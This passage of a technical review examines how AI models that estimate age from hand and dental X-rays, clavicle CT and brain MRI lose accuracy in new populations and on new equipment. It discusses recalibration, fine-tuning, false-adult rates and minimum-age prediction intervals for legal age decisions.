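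A recalibration that works for one group of patients can also fail for another in the same hospital. In Dresden, Gleamer's estimates were 4.2 months below the radiologists' readings for cancer patients but 1.4 months above them for orthopaedic patients. One correction for the whole hospital would leave both groups with an error. Age probably explains some of the difference, since the cancer patients were more than four years younger on average and the software's estimates fell further below the radiologists' readings in younger children. The radiologists also knew each child's age and diagnosis, which may have influenced their readings.

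### Local training images in Turkey

A hospital with a few thousand labelled X-rays can train a network on them instead of only correcting its outputs. Öztürk, Yüce and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic bone age assessment*, did this with 2,730 radiographs from Bağcılar Hospital in Istanbul. They used the design of the 2017 contest winner and added a program that finds the hand and crops the image around it. They trained the network three times, once on the hospital's images, once on 18,757 public images from the RSNA and RHPE collections, and once on both together. Before training, they set aside 273 Turkish and 273 public images for testing. The table gives the MAE in months.

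| Training images | Public test images | Turkish test images |
|---|---|---|
| Public only | 6.2 | 16.5 |
| Turkish only | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| Both | 6.9 | 11.4 |

Adding Turkish images to the public training images cut the error on Turkish children by about five months (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 7.6 months) and made no significant difference on the public images. Training on Turkish images alone also gave a lower error on Turkish children than training on the public collection, which was about seven times as large. Adding the public images to the Turkish ones may have reduced the error on Turkish children further, from 12.7 to 11.4 months, but this difference could be due to chance.

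The public model's error of 16.5 months could reflect differences in the images and labels as well as in how Turkish children's bones develop. Some of the Turkish images showed the whole forearm up to the elbow, others cut off part of the fingers, and X-rays of infants often included a parent's hand. The hospital also labelled its images differently. A radiologist checked each original report and accepted it if the two readings were within six months of each other; otherwise, that radiologist and a senior colleague agreed on a new reading. Even the model trained on both collections had an error 4.5 months larger on the Turkish images, which suggests that these images were harder to assess or had less reliable labels.

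Across the two test sets, the 30 children with a bone age under three years had an average reference label of 29.9 months. The public model's estimates for them averaged 46.8 months, and the combined model's averaged 31.6. The pull towards the average training age can't explain much of this gap, because children under three made up only about 3% to 4% of the training images for both models. However, the combined model's training images also included Turkish infants' X-rays, some of which showed an adult hand.

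Öztürk and colleagues did not recalibrate the public model. Fitting a straight line to about a hundred Turkish images, as in Georgia, would have shown how much of the model's error was a consistent bias that a hospital could remove without training a network.

### Three readers in Seoul

In *External validation of deep learning-based bone-age software*, Lea, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested another commercial product called BoneAge, from the South Korean company VUNO, at a hospital in Seoul. The 474 children, aged 4 to 17 years, had come to the hospital's endocrinology clinic for a growth check, and all were within the normal height range. A radiologist with 20 years' experience, a trainee radiologist and a paediatric endocrinologist each used the atlas to estimate bone age from every X-ray. Lea and colleagues kept the three sets of readings separate, so the software's error can be compared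 across readers. All figures are in months.

| | MAE against the software | MAE against chronological age |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced radiologist | 7.21 | 12.11 |
| Trainee radiologist | 7.88 | 12.78 |
| Endocrinologist | 10.60 | 17.71 |
| Software | – | 11.06 |

The software's estimates were generally higher than the two radiologists' readings of the same X-rays but lower than the endocrinologist's, so even the direction of its bias depended on the reader. A hospital would therefore lower the estimates if it recalibrated the software to the experienced radiologist, and raise them if it used the endocrinologist.

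Lea and colleagues suggest that the endocrinologist did worse because of the time pressure of reading images during clinic hours. A consistent habit of reading too high fits the results better. Haste would normally make readings more erratic, but the endocrinologist's readings had the highest correlation with chronological age, at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for the software and 0.83 and 0.80 for the radiologists. Simply recalibrating the endocrinologist's readings would remove much of the error.

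The software overestimated chronological age by 6.9 months on average, mostly in children over ten. Lea and colleagues conclude that it performed at least as well as the radiologists, but the study offers little support for this in boys, who made up only 35 of the 474 children. The differences between the software's estimates and actual ages had an overall scatter of about 11.6 months, so the average difference would be uncertain by about four months in either direction for boys and about one month for girls. In Georgia, Deeplasia's offset was nearly twice as large in boys as in girls, and a difference of that size would be hard to detect in the Seoul sample.

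In a later study of Korean orthodontic patients, *Comparison of Two Artificial Intelligence Programs for Bone Age Assessment* (2026), VUNO's estimates exceeded chronological age by 18 months in 12-year-old girls and 22 months in 13-year-old girls. In boys, the estimates were generally too high from the age of nine, by up to nearly 22 months. Some of this gap may be real early maturity compared with the atlas, but a court that took the estimate as the child's actual age could still be wrong by almost two years.

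### BoneXpert's self-check

Recalibration works only if the software can read the new images. BoneXpert, which more than 200 hospitals use, checks this before it returns an estimate. It outlines each bone and estimates a separate age for each of the 21 long, tubular bones of the forearm, palm and fingers, rather than passing the whole hand through one network. It discards a bone whose shape or density doesn't match its model of normal bones, or whose estimated age is too far from the hand's average. The limit is 2.4 years in children over seven and narrows to 1.2 years at birth. If fewer than eight bones remain, BoneXpert rejects the image. It also rejects images that are too blurred or heavily sharpened, and X-rays of nearly mature hands if it can't use the radius, the forearm bone that keeps changing longest.

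*Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination*, which has an author from BoneXpert's maker, Visiana, reports that the program rejected 59 of 14,036 RSNA images (0.4%) for having too few usable bones and another 80 for excessive sharpening. To look for errors among accepted images, the team took 8,250 from Tübingen, Germany, and selected 121 on which BoneXpert and the original reader differed by more than 1.8 years. Three experts reread these without seeing either result. BoneXpert differed from their average by more than 1.5 years in six cases, and the original reader did in 72.

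This is good evidence that the program makes fewer gross errors than a single reader on familiar images. But its training data included the Tübingen images, so the comparison provides little evidence of how it would perform on a new population. The search would also have missed any error that the program and the original reader both made.

The self-check works best on hands that look abnormal. In the German test by Rassmann, Keller and colleagues, BoneXpert rejected 11 of 25 X-rays of children with achondroplasia, a genetic disorder that shortens the bones. Among the X-rays it accepted, its accuracy still dropped for children under five.

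If a healthy child from an unfamiliar population has normally shaped bones, the program can return a wrong age without warning. Minty, Mahomed and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method*, provide the most direct evidence that BoneXpert can disagree with human readers without flagging a problem, though their patients had growth and hormone disorders. They ran BoneXpert on 260 X-rays from three hospitals in Johannesburg, and it rejected six. On 31 images, its estimate differed by more than 1.5 years from the average of three local readers. An outside reader then assessed those 31 and came closer to the local readers in 23 cases and to BoneXpert in eight. For one girl, the local readers averaged 5.7 years, the outside reader estimated 4.7 and BoneXpert estimated 8.6.

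The check may have accepted these images because it compares each bone with the other bones of the same hand. It can detect one finger bone that seems three years too old, but if the program overestimates every tubular bone by three years, the estimates agree with one another and pass.

However, the disagreement may have arisen because the Johannesburg readers, including the outside one, relied more on the carpals, the small bones of the wrist, than BoneXpert does. The program calculates its main bone age from the tubular bones alone and reports a separate carpal age. Of the 31 disputed images, 24 had a carpal age, and in 20 of those it was closer to the local readers' average than the main estimate was. Across the whole sample, weighting the carpals and tubular bones equally matched the readers best. Minty and colleagues also uploaded the X-rays as JPEG files without a stated resolution,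 instead of the hospital format intended for clinical use, so the program had to infer the scale from the size of the hand.

A hospital that monitors only how many images the software rejects can miss a bias that affects a whole group. *Automated Determination of Bone Age in a Modern Chinese Population* (2013) reports that an earlier version of BoneXpert rejected only 0.2% of good-quality images. On average, its estimates matched the manual readings for boys but were 0.37 years lower for girls.

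## Dental models tested away from where they were trained

A hand X-ray reveals little about a person's age after the late teens, when the bones of the hand finish growing. Teeth and jaws keep changing throughout life, so a panoramic radiograph can be used for people of any age. However, the signs of age it shows differ between children, older teenagers and adults, and so do the ways an estimate can go wrong.

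Permanent teeth form in a child's jaw in a fairly regular sequence, and staging methods such as Demirjian's use that sequence to estimate age. Kokomoto, Kariya and colleagues (2024) explain in *Automatic dental age calculation from panoramic radiographs using deep learning* that a dentist can also measure parts of the teeth and enter the lengths into a formula. In late adolescence, the estimate depends largely on the third molars.

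Tooth development typically ends by about age 24 (Oliveira, 2024, *Estimating Human Age Using Machine Learning on Panoramic Radiographs*), after which dentists have to rely on signs of ageing. One sign is the shrinking of the pulp chamber, the soft core of a tooth, as new dentine builds up on its walls. Decay also triggers dentine growth, so a 30-year-old who had many cavities as a child can have the narrow pulp chambers of a much older person. Networks also use features outside the teeth. The best one in *age estimation using panoramic radiographs by transfer learning* (2022), with a mean absolute error of 2.83 years, drew on the sinuses above the upper teeth and on the body and angle of the lower jaw. Missing teeth, crowns and bone loss become more common with age too, but they depend heavily on a person's health and dental care.

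Equipment and handling probably matter more for dental X-rays than for hand X-rays. A panoramic machine scans around the head and shows only one layer clearly. *Estimating chronological age through learning local and global features of panoramic radiographs* states that images of the same patient can be extremely different depending on the positioning, the machine and the radiographer's skill.

### An over-18 classifier in Brazil

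Constantinou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify people as minors or adults, using 1,764 panoramic radiographs of Bosnians and Lebanese aged 14 to 24. The medical-education site Omnicuris reports that they compared two kinds of network and three methods: choosing directly between minor and adult, choosing among several classes, and estimating an age that the researchers then compared with 18. Choosing directly worked best. The best network, an EfficientNetV2, classified 90% of the internal test images correctly. On radiographs of 1,579 Brazilians, its accuracy fell to 81% and its specificity was 0.61.

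Specificity is the share of the negative class that a classifier gets right, so its meaning depends on which class is negative. The paper's title describes the task as classifying the age of majority, "≥18 years", which makes adults the positive class and minors the negative one. On that reading, the network classified 39% of the Brazilian minors as adults (the false-adult rate). Such errors harm children, who could face an adult court or be placed in adult accommodation.

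The network misclassified adults less often than minors. Its accuracy was 81% overall and 61% for minors, so its accuracy for adults must have been above 81%. It therefore misclassified fewer than 19% of adults, compared with 39% of minors.

By the same arithmetic, the overall accuracy depends heavily on the share of adults in the sample. Even if the network classified every adult correctly, adults must have made up about half of the Brazilian sample for the accuracy to reach 81%. With only minors in the sample, the accuracy would have been 61%.

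An agency could reduce the harm to minors by raising the score needed to classify someone as an adult, but more adults would then pass as minors. Raising this cut-off would not undo the whole loss, because the network had become worse at telling the two groups apart, as well as too ready to classify people as adults. Its area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen adult gets a higher score than a randomly chosen minor, fell by a statistically significant amount from its internal value of 0.93. The AUC doesn't depend on any cut-off, so
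 changing the cut-off would not restore it.

Part of the fall may be due to the minors' ages, since specificity is lower in a test sample with more 17-year-olds even if nothing else changes. For comparison, the network in *Binary decisions of artificial intelligence to classify third molar development* had a specificity of 0.80 to 0.92 at age thresholds of 14, 16 and 18. But its sample included children as young as six, which makes high specificity easier to achieve, and the researchers tested it on images from the same collection as the training images.

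Constantinou and colleagues also produced heatmaps of the image regions that most influenced the network's decisions, and these highlighted relevant dental structures. The network is therefore less likely to have relied on something irrelevant, such as a label in the corner of the image. However, it could still use the right tooth and estimate its root growth incorrectly, and the heatmaps would not reveal that error.

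The network was trained on images from Bosnia and Lebanon, and it was less accurate in Brazil. Constantinou and colleagues pooled the Bosnian and Lebanese images, so their internal test could not have revealed the problem. Training on one country and testing on the other would have given an early warning. Both the people and the radiographic procedures in Brazil differed from those behind the training images, so the result does not show how much each contributed to the loss of accuracy.

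### From the Northeast of Brazil to the Southeast

Oliveira's dissertation used far more images, all from Brazil. The training images came from the Federal University of Pernambuco (UFPE) in the Northeast, which supplied 10,036 radiographs of patients aged 2 to 96. The outside images came from the dental school of the University of Campinas (Unicamp) in the Southeast, which supplied 11,686 radiographs of patients aged 2 to 89. The two groups had similar shares of women and average ages (38.2 years at UFPE and 35.6 at Unicamp), so the mix of ages is unlikely to explain a large difference in error.

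The network's mean absolute error was 3.10 years on held-out UFPE patients and 4.97 years on Unicamp patients, whose ages it overestimated by 3.26 years on average. The 95% limits of agreement, which should contain about 95% of individual errors, ran from 8 years too young to 15 years too old.

Oliveira then tried fine-tuning, or continuing to train a finished network on new images, usually in small steps so that it keeps most of what it has learned. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, was about a thirtieth of the original, and the extra training lasted 20 passes through the images instead of 100. One version used only Unicamp images, and another used images from both universities. For comparison, Oliveira also trained new networks from scratch on both sets, with and without altered copies of the images. All errors in the table are in years, and positive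 signed errors are overestimates. The signed errors in the last row are calculated from the dissertation's test statistics.

| Training | MAE, UFPE | MAE, Unicamp | Mean signed error, UFPE | Mean signed error, Unicamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UFPE only | 3.10 | 4.97 | −0.25 | +3.26 |
| Then fine-tuned on Unicamp | 3.61 | 3.55 | −1.68 | +0.58 |
| Then fine-tuned on both | 3.25 | 3.69 | −0.05 | +1.01 |
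| From scratch on both | 3.36 | 3.48 | −0.24 | −0.09 |
| From scratch on both, with altered copies | 3.28 | 3.24 | −0.69 | −0.42 |

Fine-tuning on Unicamp images reduced the error there by 1.42 years, about three quarters of the gap between the two universities. But this took roughly 9,300 local training images, and the dissertation doesn't test how much a hospital with a few hundred images would gain.

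A hospital could have obtained part of the improvement without training anything. The mean squared error splits into two parts:

mean squared error = (mean signed error)² + variance of the errors.

At Unicamp, the original network overestimated age by 3.26 years on average. Its mean squared error was 43.9 = 3.26² + 33.3, where the first term is the squared average error and the second is the variance of the errors. Fine-tuning on Unicamp images reduced the mean squared error to 24.1 = 0.58² + 23.8. Subtracting 3.26 years from every original estimate would have reduced it by 10.6, slightly more than half of the 19.8 improvement from fine-tuning. A hundred local patients with known ages would be enough to estimate the average error to within about 1.1 years.

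However, subtracting three years from every estimate would have made the estimates for children worse. Oliveira reports that the original network performed relatively well on Unicamp patients up to 18 and that its errors grew with age. A correction that varies with age, like the straight line fitted in Georgia for bone age, would suit these errors better.

Fine-tuning on Unicamp images also made the network underestimate the ages of UFPE patients, in the Northeast, by 1.68 years. Its average estimate dropped by 2.7 years at Unicamp, where it had been too high, and by about half as much (1.4 years) at UFPE, where it had been nearly right. Including UFPE images in the fine-tuning prevented this almost entirely. It also raised the MAE at Unicamp by 0.14 years, a difference that chance could explain. If several hospitals share one model, old images therefore belong in the fine-tuning set along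 with the new ones.

Some individual errors remained after every attempt at retraining. One 29-year-old had lost several teeth and much of the surrounding bone. The original network estimated the patient's age at 47.2 years, the version fine-tuned on Unicamp images at 47.0 and the version fine-tuned on both sets at 46.3. The network trained from scratch on both sets estimated a 31-year-old's age at 51, which a dental specialist attributed partly to dentine that had built up in response to childhood decay. Adding images from the same region does little to correct such errors if few of the young people in them have teeth that look decades older than they are.

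Old patients also remained difficult for the network trained with altered copies, which underestimated the ages of three patients in their eighties by 19 to 22 years. Oliveira blames the copies for strengthening the imbalance between common and rare ages, but making the same number of copies of every image leaves the proportions unchanged. The shortage of old patients in the original data is enough to explain the errors, since it leads to age mimicry.

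### Region or equipment

Oliveira attributes the original loss of accuracy to regional differences and suggests that nutrition and access to dental care affect teeth in ways that the UFPE images did not capture. But the two universities also used different machines. UFPE used the Planmeca ProMax, while Unicamp used the Instrumentarium OP100 and OP300, and the Unicamp images had softer contrast. Because every Northeastern patient was imaged on one make of machine and every Southeastern patient on another, no analysis of the overall errors can separate the effect of region from that of equipment.

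The mix of patients also differed between clinics, with a higher proportion of people without teeth at Unicamp. This is a population shift, but it may reflect the treatments that a dental school offers more than the people of the Southeast.

The errors were largest in adults, whose estimates depend on pulp, bone, lost teeth and dental work. If teeth developed at a different pace in the two regions, the errors should have appeared in children, whose estimates depend on tooth development. This pattern counts against a difference in growth and is compatible with differences in dental health, treatment or image contrast. Equipment could still affect children's estimates when the image is poor enough. The original network estimated one eight-year-old's age at 36.6 years, and Oliveira traces the error to an exposure unlike any in the training images.

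Oliveira's data would allow better tests than those reported in the dissertation. Comparing Unicamp patients of the same age and dental condition imaged on the OP100 with those imaged on the OP300 would keep the region constant while the machine changed. Repeating the comparison between universities using only patients who still have most of their teeth would show how much of the gap comes from toothless patients. Fully separating the effects of region and machine would require images from both regions taken on the same machine.

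### Croatian networks in Greece

*A Pilot Study on AI-Driven Age Estimation and Sex Determination* (Mitsea, Christoloukas and colleagues, 2026) tested software from the University of Zagreb on panoramic radiographs of 110 Greek patients aged 9 to 84. The Zagreb team had trained its age network on 4,035 radiographs of Croatians aged 18 or older, all taken with one type of X-ray machine. The tested version accepted panoramic images of any resolution, magnification or exposure.

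The software overestimated age by 4.16 years on average (95% confidence interval 1.91 to 6.40). The limits of agreement ran from an underestimate of 17 years to an overestimate of 25 years, which is far too wide for any decision about an individual. The average overestimate was 5.9 years for men and 2.5 years for women, but there were so few people of each sex that chance could explain the difference. The study had no Croatian comparison group, so it does not show how much of the error also occurs in Croatians.

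The software returned no age for 21 of the 110 images. Mitsea and colleagues suggest that the cause was a difference from the training data or some property of the images. Their breakdown by age group still counts all 110 patients, as if each had received an estimate, but the confidence interval and the limits of agreement are consistent with each other only if about 90 patients did.

Six of the patients were under 10, which in this sample means they were nine. Their mean squared error was 1,223, which corresponds to a root mean squared error of 35 years. The errors must have been overestimates, since underestimates that large would give ages below zero, so the software's estimates for these children were about 44. If all six received an estimate, their errors total about 210 years, which adds 1.9 years to the average bias when spread over 110 patients, or 2.4 years when spread over the 89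 who received an estimate. These children, whom the network was never trained to assess, could thus account for around half of the 4.16-year average bias.

The six children's true share of the bias is probably smaller, because some of them seem to be among the 21 people without an estimate. The limits of agreement imply a total squared error of about 11,700 for the 89 people with an estimate. Multiplying each age group's mean squared error by its published head count, which includes those 21, gives about 18,300. Leaving them out can explain the difference only if several of the children are among them, and the totals fit best if two to four of the six children received an estimate. Those children would then account for 0.8 to 1.6 years of the average bias, or between a fifth and two fifths of it.

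The estimates for the nine-year-olds were higher than 38, the average training age, so a strong pull towards that average does not fully explain the errors. A nine-year-old's jaw contains milk teeth, gaps and half-formed permanent teeth, a combination that none of the Croatian adults would have had. Training adjusts a network's weights only for the kinds of images in the training set. The network still returns an age for a very different image, but nothing in its training constrains that age. The gaps may have had the same effect on the estimates as an older adult's lost teeth, although Mitsea and colleagues did not test this.

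Most of the bias must have come from the other patients. The spread of the real ages, the estimates and the differences between them implies that each additional year of real age raised the average estimate by only 0.55 years. The estimates were right on average for people of about 57, too high for younger people and too low for older ones. This agrees with the breakdown by age, where the errors were smallest between 51 and 70. Without the few children, the slope would be somewhat steeper, but the estimates would still be right on average at about 57.

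Age mimicry alone would have put that crossing point near 38, the training average. Instead, the software overestimated the ages of Greek 38-year-olds by roughly seven to nine years. Something about the Greek images made the estimates too high. A different X-ray machine is an obvious possible cause, because the training images came from only one type of machine. Mitsea and colleagues also mention image quality, the number of teeth and the kind of dental treatment as possible causes. They had excluded toothless patients and poor images, so the cause would have to be subtler than in the worst Brazilian cases.

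The average bias of 4.16 years therefore depends on who was in the sample. A group of Greek students would have shown a much larger overestimate, and a group of pensioners might have shown an underestimate. Subtracting four years from every estimate would not correct the bias in either group.

Missing estimates also lower the published error if the software tends to return no age for the images it would have misjudged most. Rejecting such images can be useful in practice, but only if the software does it reliably, and it still estimated at least some of the nine-year-olds to be middle-aged. A dentist could quickly exclude such patients before running the software by checking for milk teeth and permanent teeth that are still forming.

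No such check would help with a 17-year-old, whose teeth can look the same as a 19-year-old's. Every label in the Croatian training set was 18 or higher, so the network had no examples that could teach it to return a lower age. It would probably place almost every older teenager above the legal threshold, and a test on adults would not reveal this, however accurate the results.

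## A dental model built from many countries' X-rays

The network that misclassified so many Brazilian minors was trained on X-rays of Bosnian and Lebanese people, and the Zagreb software on X-rays of Croatians. Training on images from many countries and machines might prevent such losses of accuracy, because the network would rely more on signs of age that hold across all of them. Venema, De Luca and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy AI-based Legal Age Estimation Using Orthopantomographs*, tried this with 10,739 panoramic radiographs of people aged 14 to 26 from twelve countries on four continents. They took ResNeXt50, an image-recognition network that normally sorts pictures into categories, changed its output to a single number, and fine-tuned it to estimate age.

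They then tested the model, called LAENet, on four samples from populations that had supplied no training images. The samples contain nearly a thousand images in total, according to DaSCI (2026), the Andalusian data-science institute to which two of the four researchers belong. DaSCI also says the project covers 16 countries on five continents, which fits if the four test countries are added to the original twelve. At least one of the four would then be on a continent that supplied no training images.

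An equal split would give about 900 images per country, but the number of countries is weak evidence of balance. A collection with 9,000 images from one country and about 160 from each of the other eleven would have the same total, and a network trained on it would be close to a single-country model.

| Test images | MAE | Placed on the correct side of 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Populations seen in training | 1.12 years | 88.38% |
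| Four unseen populations | 1.21 to 1.47 years | 83% to 92% |

LAENet's internal error is ordinary for AI models based on dental images, for which Bugelli and colleagues calculated an average MAE of about 1.1 years. Its external results are more unusual, because its MAE rose by only 8% to 31%. The error of the network from northeastern Brazil rose by 60% at a second Brazilian university, although that comparison included adults of all ages. The Bosnian and Lebanese classifier covered nearly the same ages as LAENet, and its accuracy fell by nine points in Brazil, whereas LAENet's fell by about five points at most.

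If the four samples were equal in size, each had about 250 people. With samples that small, chance alone can shift an MAE by a little over 0.1 years in either direction and an accuracy by about four percentage points. The best external MAE, 1.21 years, may therefore reflect no loss of performance, but the worst, 1.47 years, almost certainly reflects a real loss.

### Why unseen populations are a harder test

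Under a random split, every source in the test set has also supplied training images, so the network can base its estimates partly on each clinic's machines, exposure settings and mix of ages. Suppose one clinic contributed mostly 15-year-olds, and its images were darker than the rest. Lowering the estimate for every dark image would reduce the error both in training and on test images from that clinic. On dark images from a new country, the same adjustment would make the estimates for adults too low. Testing on a new source can reveal this problem.

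A model trained on a country's images can also learn to correct part of any error specific to that country, such as one caused by earlier tooth formation, but it can't do this for a country absent from training. Holding out a population usually changes the equipment too, so the increase from 1.12 to 1.47 years may reflect differences in both the people and how the images were taken.

The number of held-out populations limits the conclusion more than the number of images does. If LAENet would fail in half of the world's populations, four chosen at random would still all give good results about 6% of the time. If it would fail in a quarter of them, this would happen about 32% of the time. Four good results therefore make it unlikely that LAENet would fail in most populations, but it could easily still fail in some. The four populations were also not chosen at random, since their dental clinics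 had to keep X-rays and share them with researchers.

The large size of the training set (10,739 images), rather than the variety of countries, could explain the results. Researchers could test this by training the same network on the same number of images from a single country and evaluating it on the same four samples.

### Accuracy at 18 depends on who is tested

One of the unseen populations had an accuracy of 92%, higher than the internal 88.38%, although the MAE was higher in all four. The ages of the people tested could explain this. A model puts someone on the wrong side of 18 only when 18 lies between the person's age and the estimate. An overestimate of one year misclassifies people in the last year before their 18th birthday, and an underestimate of one year misclassifies those in the first year after it. If errors are similar at all ages near 18, averaging over them gives

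share misclassified ≈ MAE × share of the sample per year of age around 18.

If ages were spread evenly from 14 to 26, each year of age would hold a twelfth of the sample. A model with an MAE of 1.12 years would then place 1.12/12, or 9.3%, of people on the wrong side of 18, for an accuracy of 90.7%. The reported accuracy is slightly lower, which would fit a test set with somewhat more people near 18.

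Among the four unseen populations, the highest MAE is 1.2 times the lowest, but the highest misclassification rate (17%) is about 2.1 times the lowest (8%). By the same formula, differences in average error can't account for a gap that wide. The populations must also have differed in how many people were close to 18, or in how well the model did at those ages, with some contribution from chance. A sample of only 14-year-olds and 25-year-olds, for example, would give an accuracy near 100% but provide almost no information about the cases that reach a court.

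A model can also have high overall accuracy and a high false-adult rate, as in Brazil. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* (Venema, De Luca and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same four researchers, provides a more striking example. It used CT scans of the clavicle, or collarbone, whose inner end is the last part of the skeleton to finish turning to bone. The scans came from 1,158 deceased people aged 14 to 25 from New Mexico. The model placed 85% of the 232 people in the test set on the correct side of 18, yet it classified 28 of the 38 minors as adults. The average age in the collection was 21.3 years and minors were scarce, so age mimicry probably pulled the minors' estimates upwards. The dental model could likewise perform poorly on minors despite its accuracy of 83% to 92%.

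### From an estimate to a minimum age

To protect minors, a court can base its decision on the lowest plausible age instead of the most likely one. Forensic experts call this the minimum-age concept. IOFOS recommends that an expert's report give a minimum age, an estimated age with its uncertainty, or both.

In the clavicle study, Venema and colleagues took a person's minimum age from the lower end of a prediction interval. They built the intervals by conformal prediction, which sets the width from a finished model's errors on people of known age. They ran the model on the 184 people in their validation set, whose scans had not been used to fit its weights, and found that 95% of the estimates were off by no more than 3.72 years. For a new person, the interval therefore runs from 3.72 years below the estimate to 3.72 years above it. The method classifies the person as an adult only if the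 minimum age is at least 18.

For someone with an estimate of 20.5 years, the minimum age at 95% coverage is 20.5 − 3.72 = 16.78, so the method classifies this person as a minor. At 80% coverage, d is 2.09 years, so the minimum age is 18.41 and the method classifies the same person as an adult. The table shows how the choice of coverage affected the results for the 38 minors and 194 adults in the clavicle test.

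| Coverage | d, in years | Minors classified as adults | Adults classified as minors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (estimate alone) | 0 | 74% | 4% |
| 60% | 1.44 | 18% | 18% |
| 80% | 2.09 | 8% | 28% |
| 90% | 2.97 | 3% | 38% |
| 95% | 3.72 | 0% | 48% |
| 99% | 5.60 | 0% | 85% |

With the 95% interval, the model classified none of the 38 minors in this test as adults, but it classified almost half of the adults as minors. With so few minors tested, the true rate of classifying minors as adults could still be as high as about 8%.

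Venema and colleagues report that the dental model, using minimum ages at 95% coverage, correctly classified 98.2% of the minors in the test set, a false-adult rate of 1.8%. Their abstract gives no matching figure for adults, but the MAE allows a rough estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, an MAE of 1.12 years corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.40 years and a d of about 2.75 years. The number of adults misclassified as minors is then roughly the number aged between 18 and 20.75. If adults are spread evenly from 18 to 26, that is 2.75/8, or about a third of them. For the clavicle model, dividing d by eight gives 37% at 90% coverage and 47% at 95%, close to the observed 38% and 48%.

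Under the same assumptions, the dental model would misclassify about 89% of 19-year-olds as minors, but only 19% of 22-year-olds. An agency may accept this, since placing a 19-year-old in a children's home usually does less harm than placing a 16-year-old in adult detention. However, the method can seldom confirm that someone who has recently turned 18 is an adult.

The bell curve is only an approximation. It gives a false-adult rate of 0.3% for minors spread evenly between 14 and 18, well below the reported 1.8%. Either most minors in the test set were close to 18, or the model overestimates minors' ages more often than the curve implies.

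### When coverage falls short

Conformal prediction comes with a mathematical guarantee. With 99 people of known age for calibration and one new person, there are 100 errors to rank by size. If the new person is comparable to the others, so that every order of the errors is equally likely, the new error has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest. An interval that extends as far as the 95th smallest calibration error therefore contains the new person's age with 95% probability.

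The argument doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve, and it holds even for a bad model, though the intervals will be wider. But it does require new cases to resemble the calibration cases. If an asylum seeker comes from a country that supplied no images and was X-rayed on an unfamiliar machine, the case may not resemble them. Any interval whose width is based on past errors has the same weakness.

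Coverage can fall below its nominal level even when the population stays the same. In the clavicle study, Venema and colleagues used the validation set both to calculate d and to choose the network's design and when to stop training. Those choices favoured a model that happened to do well on the 184 people in that set. Its MAE was 1.34 years on the validation set and 1.55 years on the test set. If all errors grew by the same proportion and followed a bell curve, a nominal 95% interval would cover about 91% of new people from the same collection. Using a separate calibration set would avoid this problem.

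The guarantee also holds only on average across everyone. The clavicle model had larger errors for people under 17 and over 25, yet d is the same at every age. Minors made up 16% of the sample in that study. With that share, overall coverage can reach 95% even if only 80% of minors are covered, provided that 98% of adults are.

European protocols combine several examinations by taking the highest of their minimum ages. If the tooth, hand and clavicle examinations each have a 2.5% chance of giving a minimum above the person's true age, the chance that at least one does can be as high as 7.5%. The combined result therefore needs its own test, even if each method passes separately.

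The dental model's 98.2% figure does not measure coverage, the share of people whose true age falls inside their interval. If a 15-year-old receives an estimate of 20 and d is 2.75, the interval starts at 17.25. The model correctly classifies this person as a minor, although the interval misses the true age by more than two years. A tester has to measure coverage separately in each unseen population. For LAENet's four unseen populations, the abstract gives only the MAE and the accuracy at 18, so a reader cannot assume that the 98.2% holds there.

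Their higher errors suggest that coverage was lower. The table shows three ways the MAE could rise to 1.47 years, the worst external result, if errors are bell-shaped and d stays at 2.75 years. The last column also gives the false-adult rate for people just under 18.

| Errors in the new population | Coverage | Minimum age above true age |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in calibration (MAE 1.12) | 95% | 2.5% |
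| More scatter, no bias (MAE 1.47) | 86% | 7% |
| Average overestimate of 1.14 years (MAE 1.47) | 87% | 13% |
| Average underestimate of 1.14 years (MAE 1.47) | 87% | 0.3% |

Coverage is nearly the same in the last three rows, but the risk to a minor differs more than 40-fold. A test of the minimum age should therefore report how often true ages fall below the interval, as well as how often they fall outside it.

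An agency can restore coverage by recalculating d from local people with documented ages, and 99 of them can be enough, as shown above. In the population with more scatter, d would rise from 2.75 to about 3.6 years, which would raise the share of adults classified as minors from about a third to 45%.

### The claim of forensic readiness

Venema and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, their method is the only one "proven to be applicable in real forensic scenarios". They cite its robustness to geographical origin, its accuracy and its prediction intervals. They intend the method to be used alongside others, as European protocols require.

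The study goes further than most. Only 22 of the 48 studies reviewed by Bugelli and colleagues analysed a legal age threshold at all, and few reported the uncertainty around it. IOFOS asks for validation in independent samples, and testing on four unseen populations is a serious response to that. IOFOS also expects experts to check that the reference population suits the person they are examining. For an applicant from a country outside the sixteen, the expert would have to infer this from the results in other populations. "Proven" is too strong, because LAENet might still fail in a sizeable minority of populations and its intervals need checking in each one. The researchers were more cautious about the clavicle model, which they said needed external validation on living people before deployment.

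Other groups cannot inspect the dental model or its X-rays. Venema and colleagues are not allowed to share the X-rays, and they are withholding the network and its weights because Panacea Cooperative Research has a commercial interest in turning the work into a product. Three of the four researchers list Panacea as an affiliation in the clavicle paper. Two of these, Óscar Ibáñez and Pablo Mesejo, sit on its board, and all four declare a pending patent on an age-estimation method. These restrictions and commercial interests make independent tests more important, though they don't mean the results are wrong.

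Panacea offers a free online version of the trained model so that others can validate the results. According to DaSCI, it returns an age estimate, prediction intervals and a map of the image regions that influenced the estimate. A hospital with documented birth dates could use it to measure the MAE, the false-adult rate and the coverage of the prediction intervals on its own patients, and could recalibrate the estimates without access to the weights. The hospital could not fine-tune the network or check whether the training images included its own patients. It would also need permission to upload children's X-rays to a company's website, and would need to record which version of the model it tested.

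## Brain age from MRI across scanners and countries

Brain researchers train a network on MRI scans of healthy people, then use it to predict another person's age from a scan. They treat the difference between the predicted age and the documented age as a measurement, whereas in dental age estimation it is an error. *Disentangling Neurodegeneration with Brain Age Gap Prediction Models* (2025) gives the example of a 60-year-old with a predicted brain age of 70, a brain-age gap of +10 years. Researchers usually read a positive gap as a sign of disease or faster ageing.

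Most models use T1-weighted scans, which show clear contrast between grey matter, white matter and fluid. Before the network estimates an age, software usually removes the skull from the image and often aligns the brain with a standard template. The network can use any feature that changes with age, such as the thickness of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

Nobody knows a person's true brain age, so the gap is hard to check. It is a sum of several parts:

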